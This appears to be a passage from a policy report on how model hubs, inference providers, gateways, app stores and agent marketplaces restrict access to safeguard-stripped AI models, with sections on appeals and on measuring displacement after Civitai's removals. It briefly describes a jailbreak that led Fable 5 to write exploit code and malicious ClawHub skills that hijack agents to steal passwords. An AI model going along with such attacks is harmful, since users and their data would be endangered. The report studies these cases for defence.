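Listing model hashes is more complicated than listing picture hashes because hubs usually store a big model as many separate files. Suppose Alder comes in ten files and the hobbyist's changes affect only six. The other four files in Alder-Free may be identical to Alder's. If a hub lists all ten hashes, other hubs will start blocking Alder itself, along with any other derivative that keeps those four files unchanged. The hub therefore has to compare Alder-Free's hashes with Alder's first and list only the six that differ.

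Sharing also spreads mistakes. In the earlier example of a hub with two million models, two similar checks in a row still wrongly flagged 9,999 of them. If the hub passed those flags straight to ten others, the developers would have to contest them at eleven hubs. Hubs should share only the cases that a person has confirmed, with the reason and evidence attached, so that a hub with a different rule can reach its own decision. A match should lead to a review unless the law clearly forbids the content. A hub that reverses a decision has to tell everyone who received the hash.

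Such a list would reduce re-uploads of unaltered copies, which are probably most re-uploads, but hubs would still need to compare weights to catch altered copies.

### Inference providers and gateways

An inference provider can slow down a customer's requests, ask who the customer is, stop offering a particular model or close the account. Removing a model has the widest effect, because every app that gets the model from that provider stops working at once. The main drawback is that removing a model stripped of its safeguards may disable a security firm's testing tool along with a fraudster's chatbot, so the provider should give known customers some warning unless the danger is immediate.

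Developers can often switch to another provider by changing a few lines of code, because many providers accept requests in the same format. They can also run a model with 35 billion weights themselves. For one with 2.8 trillion, they need another company that has the right equipment and is willing to serve it, so a refusal by a handful of providers could significantly limit access.

An API gateway has different options because it deals with providers as well as customers. It can send a provider less traffic, withdraw a quality label, drop one of the provider's endpoints or remove the provider. OpenRouter, a large gateway, took two of these steps in November 2026 after research by Dragos.

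From July to November, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to popular AI services. Each contained a unique web link and a set of planted credentials, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud. Nobody could get a key any other way, so an attempt to use one showed that someone had read the prompt containing it. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported the results on 19 November.

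Attackers had broken into three hosting providers, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October and began testing some of the planted keys within hours.

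Dragos also found providers that seemed to ignore customers' privacy settings. One Chinese AI company's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts it received from Dragos, and in about two-thirds of those marked as private.

OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (22 November 2026) that it had removed three providers and stripped 125 endpoints of their Zero Data Retention label, which indicates that a provider won't routinely store customers' prompts and answers. Dragos had flagged some of these endpoints, and OpenRouter included others as a precaution. OpenRouter notified customers who might have been affected, and it requires assurances and validation before restoring the label.

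These providers had failed to protect data, and nobody accused them of serving stripped models. But much of the procedure would also work for a gateway that finds Alder-Free in its catalog. The 125 endpoints kept running for customers who didn't need the label, while the three providers lost all their business through OpenRouter. A gateway could likewise take a suspect model off its default list, keep it available to customers who have identified themselves, and remove a provider only for serious or repeated violations.

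The milder penalty may also have encouraged a quick fix, since a provider that had already been cut off completely would have had less reason to explain itself. On 24 November MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, published a notice in response to OpenRouter's announcement. It explained that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and opened some of them, including links in requests marked Zero Data Retention. It had since disabled the mechanism on the routes where it had confirmed the problem.

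Gateways looking for modified models will usually have weaker evidence than a planted key, which almost never triggers a false alarm. They usually rely on tests that identify a model from its answers, which are statistical and sometimes wrong. Before removing a provider, a gateway should therefore repeat the test and ask the provider for an explanation. It can skip the tests if the provider openly advertises a model stripped of its safeguards.

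Resale is harder to deal with. Some providers pass requests on to other companies, each of which can see the whole prompt. A provider that a gateway has removed may therefore still receive the gateway's traffic through another provider. Without checks for this forwarding, a gateway could drop the company serving Alder-Free and still deliver Alder-Free's answers. OpenRouter is now checking network routes for it.

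OpenRouter acted three days after Dragos published, but more than four months after the first breach. Nearly all the delay came before anyone knew there was a problem, so regular testing would probably save more time than a faster removal procedure. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run continuously.

As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed. Its own customers got a warning, but other gateways and people who buy directly from those providers may not have. Publishing the names would extend the effect of a removal beyond OpenRouter, but it would also do more harm to any provider that OpenRouter had misjudged.

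One gateway's decision can also affect seemingly separate services. Hugging Face offers more than 45,000 models from various providers through a single API, and OpenRouter announced in November that it now powers inference on Hugging Face. A provider that loses its place on OpenRouter could therefore lose customers on Hugging Face, the largest model hub.

### App stores

An app store can demand a change to an app, reject its next update, raise its age rating, withdraw it from one country, delist it everywhere or close the developer's account. Delisting stops new installations and updates. It normally leaves the app on phones that already have it, and the developer's website stays up.

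Stores have trouble telling which model an app uses, because the model usually runs on a remote server. The developer of the companion chatbot could submit it running on Alder, get approval and switch to Alder-Free the next day without changing the app's code. A store could make developers declare their model and report any change, then test the app occasionally with requests that the declared model should refuse. It would be much easier to punish a developer for a false declaration than for a vaguely unsafe app.

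"Nudify" apps are the best-known case of AI apps being removed from app stores. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported 55 of them in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Apple said it had removed 28, and Google suspended several. Apple later restored two after their developers submitted new versions. Both companies had approved the apps despite having rules against them. They had not found the apps themselves, but acted quickly once outsiders gave them a list.

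A much larger test came the same month, when people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs posted on X, the social network that xAI also owns. Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores until xAI fixed the problem, but both apps stayed. xAI first limited image editing to paying users, then blocked some kinds of picture. Apple and Google may have pressed xAI in private, and threatening to delist an app can achieve more than delisting it.

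Leaving X in the app stores was defensible because hundreds of millions of people use it for other things, but leaving the separate Grok app up is harder to justify. A small developer whose app did the same thing would have lost its listing, and the difference looks like deference to a powerful company. Apple and Google could have required xAI to switch off photo editing in the apps by a fixed date, rather than choosing between removing the apps and doing nothing.

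Minnesota passed a law banning nudification technology, and in July xAI sued to block it. Masnick (2026) thinks people should shun nudification apps but considers the law far too broad and probably unconstitutional. Until the courts decide, a store that removes such an app can more safely cite its own agreement with the developer than the Minnesota law.

### Agent marketplaces

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's computer. Its marketplace, ClawHub, offers add-ons called skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with code, that lets the agent do something new. Since the agent may have access to the user's email, files and passwords, a malicious skill can do a lot of harm.

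On 1 February 2026 the security company Koi Security reported that it had checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. It traced 335 of them to a single campaign. Many contained instructions to install a supposedly necessary program that stole users' passwords.

OpenClaw responded by letting users report skills and automatically hiding any skill with more than three reports. On 7 February, six days after Koi's findings, it announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, would check every skill. Skills that pass go live, suspicious ones carry a warning, and users can't download those flagged as malicious. VirusTotal rescans every skill daily, since a skill can change after approval.

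By mid-February Koi had counted 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to about 8%. The fall is hard to attribute to the new checks, because the number of honest skills was growing quickly and Koi's later count included skills that researchers had already exposed. The episode shows how fast a marketplace can fill with malicious listings when almost anyone can publish.

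Warning first, then hiding, then blocking is a sensible sequence for modified AI systems too. Hiding a skill during review does much less damage than deleting it, though four rivals could keep an honest competitor's skill hidden by reporting it if nobody checks the reports promptly. A marketplace should also be able to contact people who have already installed a skill, because removing the listing leaves the folder on their computers, and a password-stealing program has usually taken their passwords by then.

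But malware is an easier target than Alder-Free. Nearly everyone agrees that a skill shouldn't steal passwords, and developers have spent decades building scanners to detect such code. A skill that sends the agent's questions to a stripped model may contain nothing suspicious except the model's name. And if ClawHub removed it, the user could usually make the same change in the agent's settings. Agent marketplaces can probably do the most about stripped models by keeping them from becoming the default for people who never chose one.

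### Where to act first

For a small model like Alder-Free, the hub and the registry for home use are the places to start, followed by any app that presents the model to people who don't know what it is. Inference providers matter less because users can run the model without them. For a stripped model with trillions of weights, the order is nearly reversed. Inference providers can stop most use within minutes, while the hub has perhaps a day to remove the model before many copies exist.

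The companies should coordinate their timing if they can. A hub that announces a removal while the file is still available elsewhere gives people a reason to download it. The judgements in the table are rough and assume that the company has identified the system correctly.

| Layer | Reach | Speed | Collateral damage | Ease of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Future downloads, plus use of any version the hub runs | Minutes after a decision, but small models spread faster | Low for one file; high for an account ban | Easy: another hub, account or name |
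| Inference provider | Everyone who uses the model through that provider | Immediate | High if legitimate apps rely on the model | Easy for small models; hard for the largest |
| API gateway | Customers who reach the model through the gateway | Immediate for one endpoint | Low for one endpoint; high for a whole provider | Fairly easy: buy directly or use another gateway |
| App store | New installations and updates, in one country or all | Hours to days | High for an app with many other uses | Moderate: websites remain, and Android allows other sources |
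| Agent marketplace | New installations of an add-on | Minutes to hide a listing; days to set up scanning | Low if a review follows quickly | Very easy: install by hand or change a setting |

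## Giving notice, hearing appeals and restoring access

A company that revokes access will sometimes be wrong. Its test may have flagged a harmless model, or the developer may have since repaired a faulty one. A fair procedure lets the people affected show this. The company tells them what it plans to do and why, and considers their reply before acting. If they appeal, someone who had no part in the first decision reviews the case. They also need to know what would get the service restored. In an emergency, the company may have to act first, then give its reasons and consider their reply soon afterwards.

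Giving notice is harder when a company removes a model than when it removes a social media post. Deleting a post mainly affects its author and readers, but dozens of products may depend on one model, and their developers may learn of its removal only when their software stops working. The evidence may be a transcript in which the model gives good instructions for making a weapon, so the company can't just attach it to a notice. The uploader may also be anonymous.

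The last two problems have workable answers. A hub can tell the uploader which kind of request the model failed on, how many prompts the test used, the score and the pass mark. It can show the full transcripts only to an independent reviewer who agrees to keep them confidential. It can send the notice to the account's email address and accept an appeal from someone who gives no name. It needs to identify the person only if the outcome depends on who they are, for example when it restores a security-testing model to vetted customers. Products that depend on the model are harder to deal with, and most existing rules ignore them.

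### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, has the most detailed rules on how online services must treat people whose content they restrict. It covers services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based.

| Duty | What the company must do | Who has the duty | Are small companies exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear terms | Explain in plain language what it restricts and how it decides, including any use of automation, and apply the rules proportionately | All intermediary services | No |
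| Statement of reasons | Tell the user what it restricted, on what facts, under which law or term, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the decision | Hosting services | No |
| Internal complaints | Accept free electronic complaints for at least six months, and have qualified staff supervise the decisions | Online platforms | Yes |
| Outside dispute settlement | Engage with a certified independent body that the user chooses | Online platforms | Yes |

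A hosting service stores information for its users. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes users' information available to the public. Platforms are exempt from having to run a complaints system if they have fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A model hub run by three people would therefore have to give its uploaders reasons for its decisions but would not need a complaints system.

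Model hubs, app stores and public agent marketplaces fit the definition of a platform well. A cloud company that rents out servers is usually only a host. An inference provider is arguably hosting a model if a customer uploads it and pays the provider to run it. If the provider instead chose Alder-Free itself and sells access, it probably isn't storing anything for a user, so customers who lose access may have no rights beyond their contract.

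The Act doesn't guarantee a warning, because the host can send the statement of reasons when it imposes the restriction. The host doesn't have to send a statement if it has no electronic contact details for the user. The duty mainly protects the person whose content the host restricted, so a developer whose app relies on someone else's model may get no explanation.

The outside body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if it loses. The decision doesn't bind the platform, and the user can still go to court. People who reported content, such as someone whose photograph an "undressing" tool has altered, can also complain if a platform leaves it up.

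### The Santa Clara Principles and Hugging Face's terms

The Santa Clara Principles, a voluntary standard that civil liberties groups and academics published in 2018 and revised in 2021, are stricter than the Digital Services Act in some respects, though nobody enforces them. Under the principles, the person or panel that hears an appeal should have had no part in the original decision, whereas the Act requires only that qualified staff supervise the appeal. Users should be able to read the notice even after losing their account, and the company should tell them if a government asked for the removal.

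Hugging Face's general terms allow the company to remove content "at any time, at our sole discretion, if we have a concern", according to ConductAtlas' *Content Removal and Account Termination at Sole Discretion*, which recorded the clause in May 2026. The clause requires no notice and provides no appeal. ConductAtlas advises organisations that keep critical models on the site to hold local copies of everything they publish there.

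The Digital Services Act limits that discretion in Europe, and Hugging Face is too large to qualify for the Act's small-company exemption. An uploader in Lyon therefore has a right to be given reasons and to file a complaint, while one in Chicago may have to rely on the company's goodwill. Since Hugging Face needs this procedure for Europe anyway, it could offer the same one to everyone at modest extra cost.

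Klyman reports in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that in 2023 only two of ten leading AI developers gave users any justification when enforcing their usage policies. Some of the companies may have improved since.

### How often appeals succeed

Model hubs don't seem to publish appeal results, so the best figures come from social media. The European Commission reports that EU users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the first two years of the Digital Services Act. It says platforms reversed about 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

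These figures don't mean that platforms get a third or a half of all decisions wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and those who go on to an outside body are even more determined. Some also win by default. For example, Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, rules for the user if the platform doesn't send it the disputed content. But the success rates are high enough that a company shouldn't treat appeals as a formality.

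Appeals also correct only the mistakes that somebody contests. In the earlier example of a hub with two million models, a single test wrongly flagged 19,800. If the hub removed them all and a tenth of the developers appealed, 17,820 compliant models would still be offline even if every appeal succeeded. Many hobbyists would probably upload the model somewhere else instead of appealing.

### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

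In June the US government ordered an emergency revocation of access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff.

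The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get an export licence before giving foreign nationals access and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it didn't, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The stated reason was a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get hold of the models.

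The letter didn't give the facts behind that fear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter never identified the military intelligence uses that the models made possible, or explained why a rule about a few countries justified excluding every foreigner. Anthropic had to work out the rest from conversations. It understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards, but said it had received only verbal evidence.

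Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, because the order restricting foreigners' access took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. Any service ordered to exclude a group it can't identify must either cut off everyone or break the order.

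Products built on the models lost access too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told businesses to look for less obvious connections to the models, such as automatic fallbacks and software that always adopts the newest model. It also warned them to check whether their customer commitments and testing rules allowed a substitute before switching to one.

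Access returned in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026), officials had told Anthropic that they would end the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. This condition gave Anthropic a goal without a specific test for meeting it.

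Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic responded with a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. It also found that several weaker models, which stayed available throughout, could do everything in the report. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but the government could have checked it in a day or two if it had shared the report before acting.

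The government may have had good reason to act quickly. If officials believed that a model open to the public could build serious cyberattacks, a week's notice would have given attackers a week to use it. But urgency doesn't explain why the letter left out the evidence and the conditions for restoring access. On 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick about the evidence and the conditions, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and who could restore access.

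In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and that the law didn't require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks.

No court decided whether the order was lawful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely isn't an export. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. An emergency measure can easily end before a judge rules on it, so the procedure itself has to include a quick review.

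This case was unusually easy in practice because Fable and Mythos are closed models that nobody outside Anthropic had modified. Anthropic could switch them off for everyone within hours and switch them back on later. A hub can't do that with copies of Alder-Free that people have already downloaded. The same procedural faults would also arise with a model like Alder-Free, and an anonymous hobbyist would be much worse placed than Anthropic to deal with them. Anthropic's senior staff negotiated directly with the Commerce Secretary, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

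Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. A hub could apply the same criteria to a stripped model before suspending it. The first is the most useful, because suspending a model achieves little if others that do the same things stay online.

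### Two rulings on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Two American courts have considered how much of a hearing the government owes a company before excluding it. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one of the designations in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. Unless there is a genuine emergency, officials must notify a company before labelling it a security risk, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. The court said officials could act first against, for example,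 a suspected terrorist group that might move its money if warned.

This case shows why an early chance to reply matters. The Pentagon based the designation on a four-page memo, mainly out of fear that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government stopped defending the claim. A short exchange of letters in February might have cleared this up. Secrecy was no obstacle, since the government later filed its whole record in public.

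On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon could hear Anthropic after making the designation because it needed to act quickly. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, received a reply and on 3 June refused to change its decision. The majority reasoned that because this challenge had failed, Anthropic could no longer show that the lack of an earlier one had harmed it.

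The two rulings don't formally conflict, because they apply different laws and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. But they differ considerably on the value of a late hearing. The California court's view seems more realistic, because the Pentagon had ordered the removal of Anthropic's products before the company could reply, and officials are less likely to reverse a decision they have publicly committed to.

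Anthropic's win in California didn't restore its business with the Pentagon. A week later, a senior official confirmed that the company was still designated a supply chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case, arguing among other things that the Pentagon had skipped the notice Congress required. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

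### What governments and companies owe

Both rulings are about the government, and the constitutional right to due process doesn't oblige Hugging Face or OpenRouter to give anyone a hearing. A private company's duties come from its contracts and from statutes such as the Digital Services Act, so an American uploader whose model is removed under a sole-discretion clause would usually have a weak case.

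The Constitution can still matter if officials prompted a private removal. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the government dislikes. A hub that acts on an official request should therefore record the request and tell the uploader about it, as the Santa Clara Principles recommend.

Foreigners may have more right to contest a company's decision than a government's. The California court acknowledged that some foreign targets of exclusion orders have no due process rights. A developer in Brazil might be unable to contest an American government order but still have a right to complain to the hub if the hub offers its service in the EU.

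### Two timetables for one model

Suppose an open-weight model called Rowan has a trillion weights. Someone known only by a username adapts it for office work and publishes the result as Rowan-Desk on a hub, which also runs it for customers. Sixty products use the hosted version.

In the ordinary case, Rowan-Desk complies with 40% of harmful requests in a routine test, compared with 15% for Rowan, and nobody has reported misuse. In the emergency, a security company sends logs to the hub showing criminals using Rowan-Desk to break into hospital systems, and other freely available models fail at the same tasks.

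A simple calculation shows why the hub can act on weaker evidence in the emergency. Let *p* be the probability that the allegation is true, *H* the harm that suspending now would prevent if it is true, and *C* the cost of suspending the model if it is false. Suspending first is worthwhile if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which gives

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose a mistaken suspension would cost the sixty products $300,000. If waiting risks $9 million of damage to hospitals, the hub should suspend immediately when the probability that suspension is warranted exceeds about 3%. In the ordinary case, where waiting risks only $50,000 of damage, the hub should be at least 86% sure before suspending without notice.

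The formula is open to abuse because *H* is a guess that an accuser can exaggerate. A competitor could get Rowan-Desk suspended just by describing a disaster. The hub should therefore reproduce the dangerous behaviour itself before suspending anything, however alarming the report.

| | Emergency | Ordinary case |
|---|---|---|
| First check | Within 4 hours | Second test by day 5, with new prompts and a human grader |
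| Who decides first | Two senior staff from different teams | A trained moderator |
| Standard of proof | Staff have reproduced the behaviour and have credible evidence of imminent serious harm | More likely than not that the model breaks the rule |
| Notice to the uploader | At the moment of suspension | Day 6, before any restriction |
| Uploader's reply | By day 3 | By day 20 |
| Decision after the reply | Day 5, by an independent reviewer, who must find a violation more likely than not | Day 25, by the moderator |
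| If nobody decides in time | The suspension ends on day 7 | The model stays up |
| Dependent products | Notice within an hour, with an offer of unmodified Rowan | 30 days to move if the model loses |

The first check has to be quick because a compressed copy of Rowan-Desk takes only about 11 hours to download on an ordinary home connection.

Without an expiry date, a temporary suspension can easily become permanent because nobody gets round to looking at it again. But if suspensions expire automatically, a slow reviewer could put a dangerous model back online, so the hub could allow one extension of a week if the reviewer explains in writing why it is necessary.

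In both cases, the hub should allow a further appeal to someone who wasn't previously involved, and in the EU the uploader must have at least six months to complain. Before closing an account, the hub should have clear and convincing evidence that the uploader knowingly broke the rules. This is a higher standard than for removing one model, because closing the account affects everything else the person has published.

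In the emergency, the hub should let each developer choose between switching to unmodified Rowan and going offline, rather than silently redirecting the sixty products. One of them might be a medical records tool whose maker tested it only with Rowan-Desk, and a substitute that behaves slightly differently could cause errors that nobody notices. In the ordinary case, the hub can stop new downloads on day 25 and keep the hosted version running for existing customers until day 55.

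The first notice should also state what would restore access. For Rowan-Desk, the hub might require a repaired version to comply with no more than 20% of harmful requests on a fresh set of prompts, close to Rowan's own 15%. The hub should promise to test a repaired version within five working days and again a month later. OpenRouter similarly asks for assurances and validation before it restores a provider's privacy label. Restoring access in stages, as with Mythos 5, can also help. The hub might first restore hosted access for customers it knows and allow downloads only after the second test.

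If the hub finds it made a mistake, it should restore the model at the same address and tell everyone who received the original warning or the file's hashes.

Alder-Free's uploader won't want to restore the model's refusals. The uploader can still argue that the hub misidentified the model or misread its own rule, or ask the hub to limit access to vetted researchers. The hub should explain these options in the notice.

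## Measuring what happens after models are removed

A hub can remove the right models by a fair procedure and still change very little if people can quickly find the same files elsewhere. Measuring the effect requires knowing how many people still use the models, where they get them and what they do with them, which can't be learned by counting deleted pages. The best-documented case is Civitai, a large hub for image models that tightened its rules twice in the spring of 2025, but most of the published numbers measure something slightly different from the effect of the removals.

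### Civitai's rules and its payment processors

Civitai had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month by November 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Many of its models were adapters, which adjust a general image model to produce a particular style, character or person. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804 of them, about 15%, were adapters made to reproduce a real person's likeness. Civitai encouraged this with a leaderboard for makers of celebrity models.

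The company had already tried a narrower rule in August 2024, when it banned bounties (paid requests for a particular model or picture) that sought depictions of real people. Ghosh and colleagues still found such bounties on the site when they wrote up their study, though some may have been old listings that nobody had deleted. Either way, evaluators can't assume that content disappeared on the date a new rule banned it.

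Payment companies then forced larger changes. On 23 April 2025 Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It still allowed content showing real people, but stopped paying for it and made it harder to find. Even so, Civitai's card payments were due to stop on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. LA Weekly reported that the card processor made this decision because it was uncomfortable with AI-generated explicit content.

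On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, even if the content was innocent. Its *Policy Update* (2025) cited new laws in the United States and Europe, but the more pressing reason it gave was that the removal was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". Civitai had to finish the removal that week, though uploaders could still get their own files for a short time.

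404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of non-consensual AI pornography, "at least temporarily". Many users moved their models to another hub, Tensor.Art. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that in July Tensor.Art also restricted pornographic and celebrity models, again because of payment processors.

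### The copies on Hugging Face

Civitai users began organising an archive earlier in May, before the company announced the ban. They shared software for moving models to Hugging Face in batches, and by July their chat channel had hundreds of members. Wagner and Cetinic found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and they gave 404 Media a list. Its reporter looked up the deleted models in an index the archivists built and found over 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

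At least a tenth of the deleted models therefore had a copy on one other hub within about two months. Using the earlier count of 33,804 as the total would make it about 15%. The true share was probably higher, since the index listed only copies the archivists knew about, and other people may have saved models privately or moved them to Tensor.Art.

Not every such model on Hugging Face was uploaded because of the ban. One model of a teenage-looking actress that Transformer found in July had been on the site for almost five months, so it predated Civitai's April rules. An evaluator who counted it as displaced would wrongly attribute its upload to the ban.

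The copies were also much harder to find than the originals. Many had names like "Test model", and a search for the celebrity's name on Hugging Face wouldn't return them. Someone who knew about the separate index could still get a model easily, but a casual visitor who might have come across it on Civitai while looking for something else probably wouldn't find it. The number of surviving files doesn't measure how many users were in each group.

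### What the Monet study counted

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) attempted a much wider count in *Monet*. They searched eight hubs with 99 keywords drawn mainly from the hubs' policies, then used a language model to pick out text-to-image models and classify their advertised purposes. They found 23,947 models openly advertised for a purpose that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. Civitai had 10,678 of them, an archive site had 8,318, and Hugging Face had 621. Two experts checked a sample of 500 classifications by hand and found that the language model's precision was about 88%.

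The study's definition is broad. About 76% of the models offer sexual content and 38% copy protected characters or other intellectual property; some do both. Only 935, or 4%, reproduce real people. The study therefore covers mostly different models from those Civitai removed in May 2025, and many of the Civitai models it counts may not break Civitai's rules.

Its most striking result is a surge in April 2025, when the archive accounted for 62% of the models that appeared across the eight hubs. Of the archive's additions that month, 79% arrived on 24 April, the day after Civitai's first announcement. Since Civitai gained 451 models in April, these percentages imply that the archive added at least 577 in one day.

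Wang and colleagues call this a mass migration and suggest that the new rules influenced developers' choice of hub. But the archive collects models from other hubs, and all 8,318 of its entries came from elsewhere. Its operators could have produced the same surge with one bulk import, which seems at least as likely as hundreds of developers moving on the same day. If they did so in response to Civitai's rules, the surge would be evidence that archivists reacted quickly, but not that anyone had stopped using Civitai.

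New uploads to Civitai barely changed, falling from 451 in April to 446 in May. This is weak evidence that the rules had no effect on creation, because the ban on real people came on 22 May, too late to affect most of that month's uploads. The counts also probably leave out models that Civitai deleted before the researchers finished collecting data in May 2026. If people uploaded 700 models in April and 500 in May, and Civitai later deleted 249 of the April models and 54 of the May models, the researchers would still count 451 and 446, even though uploads had fallen by 29%.

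### Copies, survivors and downloads

Wang and colleagues report that 40.76% of the models on the hubs (9,760 of 23,947) were mirrored from other platforms. This includes every entry on the archive, which exists to mirror content. Without the archive, the figure is 1,442 of 15,629, or about 9%. The study also counts versions and copies separately, so a model on three hubs can appear three times. The 40.76% is therefore the share of entries labelled as copies, and an evaluator would need to group the copies together to find what share of distinct models had spread.

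Another figure, 11.99%, is the share of the archive's 8,318 entries whose originals had gone from Civitai (997 entries). It is easy to misread as the share of banned models that survive, but calculating that would require dividing the number of survivors by the number of models banned. The figure would be 11.99% whether Civitai had banned 1,000 models of the kinds studied, in which case almost all survived, or 50,000, in which case about 2% did.

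Most of the archived models had not been banned from their original hub, so the archive served as a backup for them. About 31% of its entries had no direct link to a mirrored file, only links to pages on other hubs.

Download counts are also hard to interpret. The archive's models averaged 23,023 downloads each, against 1,549 on Civitai, but this difference is weak evidence that the audience moved. One model had 19 million downloads, more than all the study's Civitai models combined, so it must be listed on the archive, where it accounts for about a tenth of the total. The archive may also have copied download counts from the original hubs, and it probably over-represents models that were already popular. A fall on Civitai followed by a rise elsewhere would be better evidence of displacement, but the available figures are running totals without dates.

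### How much worse the modified models are

The effect of a removal also depends on what people can do with the models that remain. Wang and colleagues tested 170 of the modified models and 18 of the base models they were built on with 34 harmful prompts. Another AI model rated each picture's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07. The modified models averaged 3.42 on prompts matching their advertised subject, or 3.49 when the researchers added the words that activate an adapter.

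The base models' average covers all 34 prompts, while the higher averages cover only the prompts in each modified model's specialty. Across all 34, the modified models scored 3.12 without the special words, hardly more than the base models. Some of the larger gap may reflect which prompts the researchers included. A fairer test would compare each base model with its modified version on the same prompts.

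The main harm of a real-person adapter is that it makes explicit pictures look like a specific woman who never agreed to them. Even a perfect version of this test would miss that harm, because a base model might get the same score with an equally explicit picture of nobody in particular. To measure what removing the adapter achieves, the test would also have to check how closely the pictures resemble her.

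### A formula for net reduction

A simple formula separates the size of a removal from its effect. Let *s* be the share of all use that depended on the removed pages, and *d* the fraction of that use that moves elsewhere. The net reduction is

*N* = *s*(1 − *d*).

Suppose people use a group of models 1,000 times a week, and 600 of those uses depend on one hub. The hub then deletes the models.

| | Low displacement | High displacement |
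|---|---|---|
| Weekly uses before removal | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Uses that depended on the hub | 600 | 600 |
| Share that moves elsewhere | 20% | 90% |
| Uses that continue elsewhere | 120 | 540 |
| Weekly uses after removal | 520 | 940 |
| Net reduction | 48% | 6% |

The hub deletes the same number of files in both cases, so counting only deletions would not distinguish them. If publicity about the removal attracts new users, *d* can exceed 1, which means total use rises.

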